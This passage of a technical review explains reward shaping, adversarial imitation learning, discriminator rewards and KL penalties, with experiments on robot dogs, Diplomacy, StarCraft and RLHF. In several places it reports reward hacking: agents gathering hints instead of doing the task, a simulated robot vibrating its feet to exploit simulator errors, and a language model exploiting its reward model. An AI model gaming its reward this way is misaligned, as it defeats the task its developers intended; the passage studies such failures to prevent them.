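The speed hints are a fairer test because speed is part of the state. For these hints, the theory predicts no harm to the best policy, but also no help for an algorithm that learns from whole returns. The score of 0.00 fits that prediction, and adding the same hints directly to the reward did much better. A designer who gives up the guarantee that the best policy is preserved may therefore get faster learning, but risks an agent that collects the hints instead of doing the task, as the circling bicycle did.

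### Learning how far to trust the hints

Gupta and colleagues' own method, BARFI, tries to keep the benefit of direct hints without the risk. It borrows its two nested searches from the optimal reward problem. The training reward is

r(s, a) = f(s, a) + u(s) × task reward + w(s) × hint

where f, u and w are learned. An inner loop trains the policy on r. An outer loop then measures how much task reward the policy earns and adjusts f, u and w to increase it. If a hint leads to bad policies, w can fall to zero or below.

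Retraining the policy for every small change in w would take far too long, so BARFI calculates the effect. Once the inner loop has finished, its average update Δ is zero. After a small change in w, the policy's parameters θ have to move by just enough to make Δ zero again, which gives

dθ/dw = −(∂Δ/∂θ)⁻¹ × ∂Δ/∂w

If Δ were 2w − 4θ, for example, training would stop at θ = w/2, and the formula correctly gives ½. Multiplying this derivative by the effect of θ on the task return gives the direction in which to change w. For a large network, BARFI approximates the inverse, so the computing resources it needs grow only in proportion to the number of parameters.

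The outer loop also favours training rewards that work with a small discount factor, γ. A learner with a small γ looks only a few steps ahead, so it can do well only if the reward soon shows which actions are good. Without this preference, the method could end up ignoring the hints.

In a grid world much like the bicycle problem, reaching the goal earned 100, and a misguided hint added 50 for each visit to the central square. A learner that adds the two rewards can end up circling through the centre. BARFI learned a weight that penalised entering the centre, and its policy went to the goal. In CartPole and MountainCar, BARFI stayed close to the best score whether the hints were good or bad, although in CartPole it did slightly worse than adding good hints directly.

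BARFI depends on the task reward to evaluate the hints. On the lock, if no attempt guided by the hints ever succeeded, the outer loop would have no signal to learn from. BARFI also treats the task reward as the whole objective. Gupta and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged runner, HalfCheetah, with forward movement as the task reward and a penalty for using a lot of force as the hint. When they made the penalty four times as large, the ordinary methods stopped making progress and BARFI continued to learn. That is a success if the penalty was only a guide, but an engineer who had added it to protect the motors would not want BARFI to weaken it whenever that made the robot run faster.

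## Learning a reward from demonstrations with a discriminator

A robot dog that shuffles on its knees can earn as much task reward as one that trots, and potential-based shaping leaves the two tied. To favour the trot, an engineer needs a reward that is higher for dog-like movement, but nobody knows how to write "dog-like" as a formula. *Adversarial imitation learning* instead trains a second neural network, the *discriminator*, to tell recordings of a real dog from the robot's movements. The robot earns more reward the more its movements resemble the recordings.

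### Two networks trained in turn

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, adapted the idea from image generation, where one network produces pictures and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. Their method, GAIL, repeats four steps:

1. The policy runs for some episodes, and the computer records every state and action.
2. The discriminator trains on these steps together with steps from the demonstrations. Its output, D, estimates the probability that a step came from the demonstrations. (Ho and Ermon use the opposite labels, which changes the formulas but not the method.)
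3. The computer converts D into a reward for each step the policy took.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the policy on these rewards.

The policy now behaves slightly differently, so the discriminator needs more training, and the loop starts again.

In the second step, training adjusts the discriminator to maximise the average of log D over demonstrated steps plus the average of log(1 − D) over the policy's steps. Suppose a particular action in a particular state makes up a share p of the demonstrated steps and a share q of the policy's. It contributes p log D + q log(1 − D) to the total. The slope of this expression is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is zero at

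D = p/(p + q)

Therefore D/(1 − D) = p/q, and

log D − log(1 − D) = log(p/q)

If a trotting step makes up 3% of the demonstrations and 1% of the robot's behaviour, the ideal D is 0.75 and the log ratio is log 3, or about 1.1. If a shuffling step makes up 1% of the demonstrations and 4% of the robot's behaviour, the ideal D is 0.2 and the log ratio is about −1.4. Tsao and colleagues point out that a classifier gives the ratio directly, so there is no need to estimate how common each movement is. If the discriminator has the usual logistic output, D = 1/(1 + e^−ℓ), as in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), the log ratio is the network's raw score ℓ.

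When the log ratio is the reward, the robot learns to trot more, so q rises and the reward for trotting falls. Ideally, this continues until p equals q for every step. D is then ½ and the log ratio is zero everywhere, so the discriminator is uninformative, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out. GAIL therefore produces a policy, but not a reward that an engineer could reliably use to train another robot from scratch.

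Ho and Ermon's reward was −log(1 − D), which also rises with D. They derived the method from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward that would make the demonstrator's behaviour the best possible and then trains a policy on it. Many versions are slow because they run reinforcement learning again for each candidate reward. Ho and Ermon proved that the resulting policy's discounted frequencies of states and actions are close to the demonstrator's. A penalty on the inferred rewards determines how closeness is measured. Without a penalty, the frequencies have to match exactly, so the robot could never do anything that the recordings left out. With GAIL's penalty, closeness is measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when the frequencies are identical. This divergence equals the ideal discriminator's total score plus a constant. The score is −1.39 when the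 two behaviours are identical and 0 when they never overlap.

Adversarial imitation also addresses two weaknesses of behavioural cloning. First, a cloned policy has no training data for a robot that leans further than the demonstrator did. In adversarial imitation, the policy trains on the robot's own attempts, which include such leans. These are rare in the recordings, so the discriminator gives them little reward and the policy learns to avoid or correct them. Second, cloning needs the demonstrator's actions, but a discriminator can score pairs of successive states without them. The policy can therefore learn from recordings of a dog's movements, which contain no motor commands.

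Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using policies trained on the true reward as demonstrators. On most of the harder tasks, GAIL nearly always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the demonstrator with every amount of data tested, while cloning never exceeded 60%. Cloning needed less data than GAIL on a task of reaching for a target.

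These tests put cloning at a disadvantage, because Ho and Ermon kept only about 50 steps from each recorded episode. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) note in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it is trained on the full recordings. GAIL can learn from as few as 200 demonstrated steps, but it may take 25 million steps of its own practice. Kostrikov and colleagues cut the practice needed by a factor of about ten by storing old steps and reusing them for training.

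### A style reward alongside the task reward

GAIL on its own has no task reward, so it can't train a robot to walk faster than the demonstrator or to turn where an operator wants. *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) animates characters in a physics simulation by combining a task reward with the reward from a discriminator, called an *adversarial motion prior*.

Earlier animation systems typically rewarded a character for following one recorded clip pose by pose. With many clips, they also needed a planner to choose which clip to follow at each moment. Peng and colleagues' discriminator scores only short transitions between states, so a character can combine movements from different clips in any order, and nobody has to label the clips. For an obstacle course, the task reward might measure forward progress while the clips show running, jumping and rolling.

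Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, applied the method to a real robot dog. They used the same discriminator training as Peng and colleagues, in which D can be any number and the targets are 1 for recorded transitions and −1 for the robot's own. Training minimises

average of (D − 1)² over recordings + average of (D + 1)² over the robot's transitions + gradient penalty

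The gradient penalty discourages D from changing steeply around the recorded movements, since a steep slope there could push the policy past them. Without this penalty, the ideal output is D = (p − q)/(p + q), which is 0 for a transition that is equally common in both sets. The style reward is

style = max(0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²)

This reward is 1 when D is 1, 0.75 when D is 0, and 0 when D is −1 or lower. The table compares it with the two other rewards, assuming an ideal discriminator in each case.

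| How common the step is in the demonstrations | Log ratio | −log(1 − D) | Style reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times as common as in the policy's behaviour | 1.10 | 1.39 | 0.94 |
| Equally common | 0 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| A quarter as common | −1.39 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Never occurs | −∞ | 0 | 0 |

The robot trains on a weighted sum:

training reward = 0.35 × task reward + 0.65 × style reward

Suppose the task reward is 1 for perfect tracking of the commanded speed. A robot that tracks perfectly with a style reward of 0 earns 0.35. A robot with a task reward of 0.9 and D = 0 earns 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.75, or about 0.80. Unlike potential-based shaping, the style reward can change which policy is best, so the trot now earns more than the shuffle. It can also make a robot track its commanded speed less closely, because with these weights a gain of 0.1 in style reward makes up for a loss of almost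 0.19 in task reward.

### The robot dog

Escontrela and colleagues had 4.5 seconds of motion data from a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning on the spot. They converted the dog's movements into joint angles for the A1, a four-legged robot. The task reward depended on how closely the robot matched commands for forward speed, sideways speed and turning.

The robot trained in simulation, with 5,280 copies running in parallel. In 16 hours on one graphics processor, the copies completed four billion time steps, equivalent to about 4.2 years of walking. Many methods that work in simulation fail on a real robot because the simulator is inaccurate. To reduce this problem, the experimenters varied the floor's friction, the robot's weight and the strength of its motors, and pushed it at random.

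They compared three training rewards: the task reward alone, the task reward plus the motion prior, and the task reward plus 13 style terms that other researchers had written by hand. Most of these terms were meant to discourage behaviour that a simpler reward had allowed. They included penalties for high torque, abrupt changes in action, collisions and hard contact with the ground, and each term had its own weight.

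The table gives the average speed and the *cost of transport* in simulation. The cost of transport is mechanical power divided by the product of weight and speed, so a lower number means more efficient walking.

| Measure | Training reward | 0.4 m/s commanded | 0.8 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual speed (m/s) | Task only | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| Actual speed (m/s) | Hand-written style | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
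| Actual speed (m/s) | Motion prior | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| Cost of transport | Task only | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |
| Cost of transport | Hand-written style | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Cost of transport | Motion prior | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |

The policy trained on the task reward alone matched every commanded velocity to within 0.02 metres per second. But it moved by vibrating its feet violently against the ground, which worked because the simulator modelled such contacts inaccurately. The task reward did not reflect this problem. The experimenters did not run the policy on the real robot, since doing so would probably have damaged it.

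The motion prior reduced the cost of transport by a factor of 5 to 13. The robot walked too slowly by an average of 0.06 metres per second, while the hand-written terms made it walk too fast by the same average amount, so the motion prior was no less accurate than they were. The robot also used 21% to 32% less energy with the motion prior than with the hand-written terms, for the same weight and distance.

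Escontrela and colleagues attribute the efficiency to imitating a dog, since evolution has given dogs economical ways of moving. The robot also changed its gait as animals do, switching from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed jumped from 1 to 2 metres per second. The policy followed a route with sharp turns on the real robot. It also reached speeds that were not in the recordings.

The result shows that a few seconds of data can replace a long list of hand-written terms. It is weaker evidence that a dog's movements were needed to make the robot so efficient. The hand-written reward penalised torque with a very small weight, and an engineer who cared mainly about energy could probably have improved efficiency by raising it. But they would have had to tune that weight against all the others, which the motion prior made unnecessary.

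### Block positions instead of behaviour

A discriminator can use any difference between the demonstrations and the robot's attempts, including differences that have nothing to do with the task. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) found a clear case of this in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, with a simulated robot arm that learned from camera images to lift a red block. The arm trained on the discriminator's reward, using 100 human demonstrations. The researchers used a separate score, up to 200 points per episode, only to measure success.

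An improved version of GAIL reached about 165 points. When the experimenters added a blue and a green block, which the arm could ignore, the score fell to about 30. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks stood at the start of all 100 demonstrations, so it could recognise a demonstration from the first image and gave low rewards to the arm regardless of what the arm did. GAIL did much better when the arm's training episodes started with the blocks in positions taken from the demonstrations.

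This problem tends to get worse as the robot improves. The discriminator can easily recognise a clumsy robot by its movements, but once the robot moves like the demonstrator, only irrelevant differences remain. Ordinary remedies for overfitting do not remove all of these differences, because the discriminator has to see where the blocks are to judge whether the arm is lifting one.

Żołna and colleagues' solution uses the first ten images of each episode, before the arm has done anything useful. Any difference between the demonstrator's images and the robot's at that point must be irrelevant to the task. When the discriminator classifies these images with at least 50% accuracy, training reverses its usual objective on them, so the discriminator unlearns the features it used to tell them apart. With this change, the arm scored about 180 with the extra blocks present. The method still needed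 random changes to the images' brightness, cropping and so on, without which the arm scored only about 10. It also requires the designer to know of some images that differ only in irrelevant features.

In the same study, a good discriminator was more useful than the true reward. The corrected method matched the human demonstrators on each of four tasks without deliberately added distractions. Another learner had the same demonstrations in its memory but received the true reward, which was 1 for each step in which the task was complete. It solved only the simplest task. The discriminator's reward probably worked better because it gave the arm useful feedback at every step.

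However, the demonstrations in memory account for part of the method's success. The experimenters also tried a fixed reward of 1 for every demonstrated image and 0 for every image from the robot, which gives no information about the robot's own behaviour. On the basic lifting task, the arm still earned about half as much as with the corrected method.

### Rewards for lasting longer

The formula that turns D into a reward can also favour long or short episodes, regardless of the demonstrations. The reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, so a robot can increase its total reward by prolonging the episode. The alternative, log D, is never positive, so a robot can avoid further negative reward by ending the episode early.

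Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two places and a goal. The demonstrator goes from the first place to the second and then to the goal. The learner goes from the first place to the second, back to the first, to the second again and then to the goal. An ideal discriminator that compares the two gives D = ½ for the step from the first place to the second, ⅔ for the step to the goal and 0 for the step back. With γ = 0.99, the demonstrator's route returns

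0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 ≈ 1.78

and the detour returns

0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 ≈ 2.44

The detour earns more reward, even though the discriminator correctly identifies the step back as something the demonstrator never did. The circling bicycle had the same problem, but its reward was hand-written rather than learned. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) makes the same objection to rewards that are never negative.

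The bias helps in other tasks. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopper with an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5, so the hopper earned a reward of 0.69 for every step until it fell. Without using any demonstrations, it reached about a third of the demonstrator's performance and did better than behavioural cloning. Some of GAIL's success on walking and hopping tasks may therefore come from the reward formula. The robot dog's style reward lies between 0 and 1, so it has the same bias, but this is probably harmless in a task where the robot should stay on its feet.

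On tasks where a robot arm should finish quickly, the positive reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. The log ratio can be positive or negative, but it does not fully solve the problem, because an untrained policy is easy to distinguish from the demonstrator. Most of the policy's early rewards are therefore negative, and it may learn to end episodes as soon as it can.

Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by treating the end of an episode as a state that the robot enters and never leaves. The discriminator learns a reward for that state too, by comparing how often the demonstrator and the robot are in it. The robot then gets a high reward for finishing at a stage where the demonstrator finished, and a low one otherwise. With this change, the arm learned quickly from the human recordings.

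### A reward that keeps changing

At the start of training, the robot's movements may not overlap with the demonstrations at all. A discriminator can then classify every step correctly and give all the robot's steps the same low output. Diwan's (2024) master's thesis, *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, shows that if every action has the same value c, the expected policy update is c times the average gradient of the log probabilities, which is always zero. Like a learner that never opens the lock, the robot receives a constant reward, but here the cause is a discriminator that is too accurate.

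Later in training, the reward can change unpredictably. The discriminator learns only from the demonstrations and the robot's recent behaviour, and its output for anything else is more or less arbitrary, so the reward may be misleading when an update leads the robot to try something new. The same movement can also earn a high reward early in training and a low one later. Using a motion prior, Diwan trained a simulated character to walk like a mummy. The character eventually learned to do so, but its performance fluctuated a great deal during training.

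Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by learning the reward before training the policy and then keeping it fixed. They add random noise to the recorded movements and train a network to predict the direction back to the original movement. This teaches the network to score how close any movement is to the recordings. Large amounts of noise produce a score that varies smoothly even far from the recordings, so a clumsy policy still gets some guidance, while small amounts produce a more exact score. Policy training starts with the scores learned from large amounts of noise, moves to those from smaller amounts as the policy improves, and moves back if it gets worse.

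The resulting movements were comparable to those from a motion prior on several measures, so the main gain is in stability. The log ratio falls when the policy overuses a movement, because q rises. A fixed score does not fall, so in principle a character could keep repeating the most typical part of a recording.

A character trained with a motion prior can also leave out movements, because it only has to match the general mixture in the recordings. *Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators* (Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for training characters to copy acrobatics frame by frame. The discriminator receives the differences between the character's current pose and the recorded one, such as errors in joint position and speed. Its only example of good behaviour is a list of zeros, representing a perfect match.

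A discriminator trained this way could output 1 when every error is zero and 0 otherwise, which would be useless as a reward. A gradient penalty makes the output change gradually, so smaller errors get a higher reward. As the character improves, training makes the discriminator give more weight to the errors that remain. The method performed about as well as existing systems whose designers had tuned the weight of each error by hand. But the character has to follow the recording exactly, so the method is less suitable for a robot that must choose its own gait.

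### When style gets in the way of the task

Even a perfect discriminator can reward the wrong behaviour if the task requires movements that the demonstrator never made. Suppose an operator tells the robot dog to go 1 metre per second faster than the dog in the recordings. If the robot obeys, its task reward is 1, but its movements are only a quarter as common in the recordings as in its own behaviour, so its style reward is 0.36. The total is 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0.36 = 0.58. If it keeps trotting at the recorded speed, its style reward is 0.75. Its task reward is 0.37 if that reward falls exponentially with the error, as it did for Escontrela and colleagues. The total is then 0.35 × 0.37 + 0.65 × 0.75 = 0.62, so the robot gets more reward by ignoring the command.

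With equal weights, obeying the command would earn 0.68 and ignoring it would earn 0.56. The engineer still has to choose how heavily to weight imitation, but that is one weight instead of 13. The real robot dog handled unfamiliar speeds well, but in simulation the policy was slightly slow at all four commanded speeds, which may be a mild form of this conflict. The conflict should be worse when a task is further from anything in the recordings. A style reward can also preserve the demonstrator's bad habits, because the discriminator has no information about which features of the recordings were worth copying.

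### Learning from one's own successes

An agent that has no demonstrations can imitate its own best attempts. *Self-Imitation Learning* (2018) stores past episodes and returns to the actions that turned out better than expected. If an action led to a return of R and the critic had expected V, the weight of that action in the update is

max(R − V, 0)

as *Self-Imitation Learning from Demonstrations* (2022) sets out. An action that returned 5 when the critic expected 2 has a weight of 3, and one that returned 1 has a weight of zero. The update is otherwise the same as in behavioural cloning. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained this way soon learned to pick up a key once it had done so by chance, and the key led to its next reward, for opening a door.

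On the 20-step lock, a learner that uses its first success only once barely improves. Replaying that success about 300 times at full weight would raise the chance of opening the lock to about one half, but in practice the weight shrinks as the critic's prediction approaches the reward. Self-imitation doesn't shorten the wait for the first success, and in a game of chance it may copy a bad decision that happened to turn out well.

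*Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning* (Guo, Oh and colleagues, 2018) also learns a reward with a discriminator, but uses the agent's best past episodes instead of demonstrations. The discriminator's output serves as an additional reward. This improved PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, on simulated tasks where the reward came late.

Tsao and colleagues' discriminator compares the agent's successful episodes with its failed ones. If p₊ and p₋ are the shares of a particular step in the two groups, the training reward is

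task reward + λ × log(p₊/p₋)

where λ is a weight and the log ratio has an upper and a lower limit. In GAIL, the signal disappears once the policy matches the demonstrations. This reward can still tell good steps from bad ones when the robot nearly always succeeds, because the earlier failures remain in the data. It is also less likely to block the task than a style reward. In a deterministic environment, a step that has led to success once can do so again, which is the basis of Tsao and colleagues' proof that the best policies under the combined reward are also best under the task reward.

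With this reward, a pretrained robot policy succeeded about 90% of the time on three simulated kitchen tasks, while other training rewards, including the task reward alone, did not improve it. A real robot arm succeeded over 80% of the time on three tasks, two of which it failed to learn from the task reward alone. Replacing the discriminator with a behavioural-cloning term for the successful episodes worked less well.

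Updating the set of successes during training also helped, since a version that kept only the successes from before training did worse. On two other simulated tasks, however, with 200 human demonstrations and no pretrained policy, the method was no better than GAIL. Tsao and colleagues suggest that the two rewards were nearly the same there because the untrained robot failed every time, so all of its behaviour counted as failures.

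### Discriminators for language models

The same loop could train a language model. Answers written by people, or marked right by a checker, would replace the recorded movements. The discriminator would estimate whether an answer came from that set or from the model's own attempts. Tsao and colleagues propose extending their method to language models trained on right-or-wrong rewards, but they have tested it only on robots.

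GRPO learns by comparing answers within a group, so it has no signal when every answer to a problem is wrong. A discriminator would give the model something to learn from in those cases. Even small differences in score could then produce large advantages, as with DeepSeek's language reward.

This would help if sounder reasoning earned higher scores. But a discriminator might instead identify human answers by their length or a favourite phrase, much as Żołna and colleagues' discriminator relied on block positions, and GRPO would then give these differences full weight. The risk should increase as the model's answers get closer to the human ones.

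A discriminator has an advantage over a fixed learned reward, such as the helpfulness score that DeepSeek's model came to exploit. If a strange phrase earns a high reward and the model starts to use it everywhere, the phrase becomes a reliable sign that the model wrote the answer. The next round of discriminator training should then lower the reward for that phrase. The drawback is that the reward keeps changing, which makes training less stable.

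A language model's resemblance to human writing can also be measured without a discriminator. The model gives a probability to every word it writes, and a second model trained to imitate people can give a probability to the same word, so the ratio between the two can be computed directly.

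## Keeping the policy close to an imitation of people

Developers can keep an imitating model fixed as a *reference policy* and train a second policy to earn reward, with a penalty for moving its probabilities away from those of the reference. This penalty helped agents play Diplomacy with people and reach a high level at StarCraft. It is also a standard part of training language models on human preferences, but several groups that train models to reason have dropped it.

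### A price for unusual actions

Let π₀(a) be the probability that the reference policy gives to an action a, which could be a single move or a whole answer. The new policy π trains to maximise

average of r(a) under π − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average of log(π(a)/π₀(a)) over the actions that π takes. It is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as π gives more probability to actions that the reference policy π₀ rarely takes. β is the penalty for each unit of divergence.

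The best policy has a simple formula:

π\*(a) = π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, put the whole objective inside one average, of r(a) − β log π(a) + β log π₀(a). This equals −β times the average of log[π(a) / (π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β))]. The denominator is Z × π\*(a), so the objective is

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent that passes through a sequence of states.

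In the rearranged average, the penalty splits into two terms. The first, β log π₀(a), rewards actions that the reference policy often takes. The second, −β log π(a), averages to β times the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices, so it rewards variety.

Suppose there are three actions. The last three columns show how often the best policy takes each one.

| Action | Reference probability | Reward | Reward + 0.1 log π₀ | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
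|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.6 | 0.59 | 87% | 31% | 0.0001% |
| B | 9.9% | 0.9 | 0.67 | 13% | 68% | 40% |
| C | 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.1% | 2% | 60% |

Maximising the task reward alone would always choose C. With β = 0.1, B has the highest reward after the imitation term, and the entropy bonus keeps the policy from choosing B every time. The reference policy chooses B 99 times as often as C. C's task reward is 0.1 higher than B's, which multiplies its odds against B by exp(0.1/β). This factor is 2.7 at β = 0.1 and 148 at β = 0.02. C becomes more likely than B once β falls below about 0.022.

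The penalty depends only on how rare an action is, so β = 0.1 limits C to 2% whether C is an excellent move that people rarely find or a move that exploits a mistake in the reward. This limit is useful against the exploit, but it loses most of the value of the excellent move.

The reward for each action is reduced by a penalty of β log(π(a)/π₀(a)), where π is the new policy and π₀ is the reference policy. The log ratio is the one an ideal discriminator would estimate, with the opposite sign and with the reference policy in place of the recordings. Calculating it directly avoids the instability of training a discriminator, but requires a reference policy with sensible probabilities. If the reference policy gives an action zero probability, the new policy can never take it, whatever the reward.

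### Keeping variety when the reward is right

Maximising reward alone can be a mistake even when the reward is perfect. If one answer scores higher than all others, the policy that maximises reward always gives that answer, so a model trained to tell stories would tell the same story every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this *distribution collapse* and cites reports of less fluent or less varied output in translation, summarisation, dialogue and programming.

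With the penalty, the best policy can still give every answer that the reference policy can, but it gives high-scoring answers more often. Korbak and colleagues therefore interpret the formula as Bayesian updating. The reference policy is the prior belief about what to write, the reward is the evidence, and β sets how much weight the evidence gets.

The penalty can also decide between policies that earn the same task reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference model's answers to a problem are right and in clear English 18% of the time, and right but in a mixture of languages 2% of the time. At β = 0.1, the best policy makes every right answer exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely relative to the wrong ones. It is right 99.98% of the time, and its clear answers still outnumber its mixed ones by nine to one. The task reward alone would be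 the same for any split between them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general case, in which many policies are equally good under a right-or-wrong reward and a very small penalty selects the one that gives right answers in the same proportions as the reference model.

Potential-based shaping, by contrast, does not break such ties. However, real training may not get close to the ideal solution. The standard version of GRPO includes a KL penalty, but DeepSeek still added a separate reward to keep DeepSeek-R1 writing in one language.

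### Diplomacy without human conventions

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18. All players reveal their orders at the same time. In the *no-press* version they can't talk, but they still need to cooperate. For example, one player's unit can support another's attack, but only if the two orders match. If nobody wins, each player's score is the square of their own centre count, divided by the sum of the squares of all players' centre counts. Seven equally good players would therefore average 1/7, or 14.3%.

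Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by *self-play*, against copies of itself. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA beat top human players, averaging a score of 87% over 26 games. The result was very different with seven players. The table shows how one agent scored against six copies of another. SearchBot combines a policy that imitates people with a search that looks one step ahead. HumanDNVI-NPU started from networks trained on human games and then learned by self-play, while a fixed human-like policy proposed its moves.

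| One agent | Six opponents | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA does well among copies of itself but scores below average among human-like agents. SearchBot does even worse among copies of DORA, so weak play alone doesn't explain DORA's result. Agents from two runs of the same training method also did badly against each other. Bakhtin and colleagues infer that self-play can settle on any of several *equilibria*, sets of strategies in which no player gains by changing alone. An agent can play one equilibrium well and still fail to coordinate with players who follow another.

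The reward for winning was correct, but DORA trained with the wrong partners. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent. In Diplomacy, seven players need each other's help, so success depends on following the other players' conventions, much as a self-driving car has to fit in with human drivers. An agent can learn these conventions from records of human games, but not from the rules alone.

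### Searching near human play

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) used human games throughout training. On each turn, their agents look one step ahead and search for an approximate equilibrium in which every player maximises

expected score − λ × KL(player's policy ‖ human imitation policy)

This is the same objective as before, with λ in place of β. Suppose people play one move a thousand times as often as another. At λ = 0.1, the rarer move's expected score must be 69 percentage points higher for the policy to play both equally often. At λ = 0.0001, it needs to be only 0.07 percentage points higher.

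The search models the players with different values of λ, usually between 0.0001 and 0.1, so it predicts that some will follow human habits closely and others will play mainly for the best result. Except on the first turn, the agent chooses its own move with λ = 0.0001, so it hardly imitates people directly. Human data affect its play mainly through its predictions of the other players and the position values learned in self-play.

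Bakhtin and colleagues trained two such agents. Diplodocus-Low learned from simulated players with λ of 0.0001 or 0.1, and Diplodocus-High from players with 0.01 or 0.1. They compared both with DORA and with BRBot, which learned to maximise its score against opponents that only imitated people. BRBot had no penalty on its own moves.

Each agent played 50 games in a tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Every game had one agent and six people, all anonymous. The organisers paid players by the hour rather than by results, to discourage collusion. The Elo ratings below adjust for the strength of the opponents and for the country each player started with. The ranks are among the 43 participants, including both people and agents, who played at least five games.

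| Agent | Average score | Elo rating | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 181 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 152 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 119 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | −20 | 32 |

The human-regularised agents did about twice as well as DORA. Their lead over BRBot is smaller than the margin of error, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament doesn't clearly show that they are better than BRBot, or prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people. Most of the gain over DORA may therefore come from practising against human-like opponents, whether or not the agent's own moves are penalised.

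Diplodocus had a clearer advantage in a test among computer agents, with average scores of 28% and 29%, compared with 18% for BRBot and 13% for DORA, and a standard error of one point. But five of the eight opposing agents used the same kind of regularised search as Diplodocus, which may have made them easier for it to predict.

Three expert players also judged the agents without knowing which was which. All three chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, although they disagreed about which of the two. One expert called Diplodocus-Low very weak. The experts complained in similar terms that DORA attacked too many players at once and seemed not to expect them to retaliate.

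An agent that starts from human play can still drift away from it during training. The agent DNVI began with the human imitation policy and then trained by self-play without a penalty for moving away from that policy, and its predictions of human moves got worse as training continued. Diplodocus-High improved its score while still predicting human moves well.

### StarCraft and the search for a strategy

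Human games can also help when there is nobody to cooperate with. DeepMind's AlphaStar, presented in 2019, plays the video game StarCraft II, in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a game has thousands of steps. The task reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discounting.

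This reward is accurate but makes new strategies hard to discover. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will at first use aircraft badly and lose more games, so training will discourage building them even if skilful use of them would win. The reward is deceptive in the same way as a maze with a dead end close to the goal.

Vinyals and colleagues first trained AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Imitation alone produced an agent that ranked above 84% of human players. They then started reinforcement learning from this imitation policy, with a KL penalty that kept the agent near it. In some games, they also gave the agent extra rewards for following a strategy sampled from the human records, such as constructing buildings in a particular order.

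The researchers measured how much each of these contributed by adding them one at a time in a smaller experiment.

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Without human games, the agent was rated below the game's built-in "very easy" opponent (418). Reinforcement learning that started from the imitation policy improved on it by only 84 points, but adding the KL penalty gained another 380. In this rating system, a 380-point lead corresponds to winning about 83% of games. Starting with human knowledge was much more useful when the penalty preserved it during training.

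The comparison covered one map and one of the three playable races, with a limit of 10 billion training steps, so an agent without human data might still catch up with far more training. The final AlphaStar, after 44 days of training, ranked above 99.8% of active human players, so the penalty didn't confine it to the level of the people it had imitated.

### Rewards learned from human preferences

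For a request such as "explain why whales migrate", no rule can check whether an answer is good. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. The reference policy is usually the language model as it was before this stage, trained on human text and demonstrations of good answers.

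The reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on, and a policy can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, as DeepSeek's did. The KL penalty discourages strange answers because the reference policy would rarely write them.

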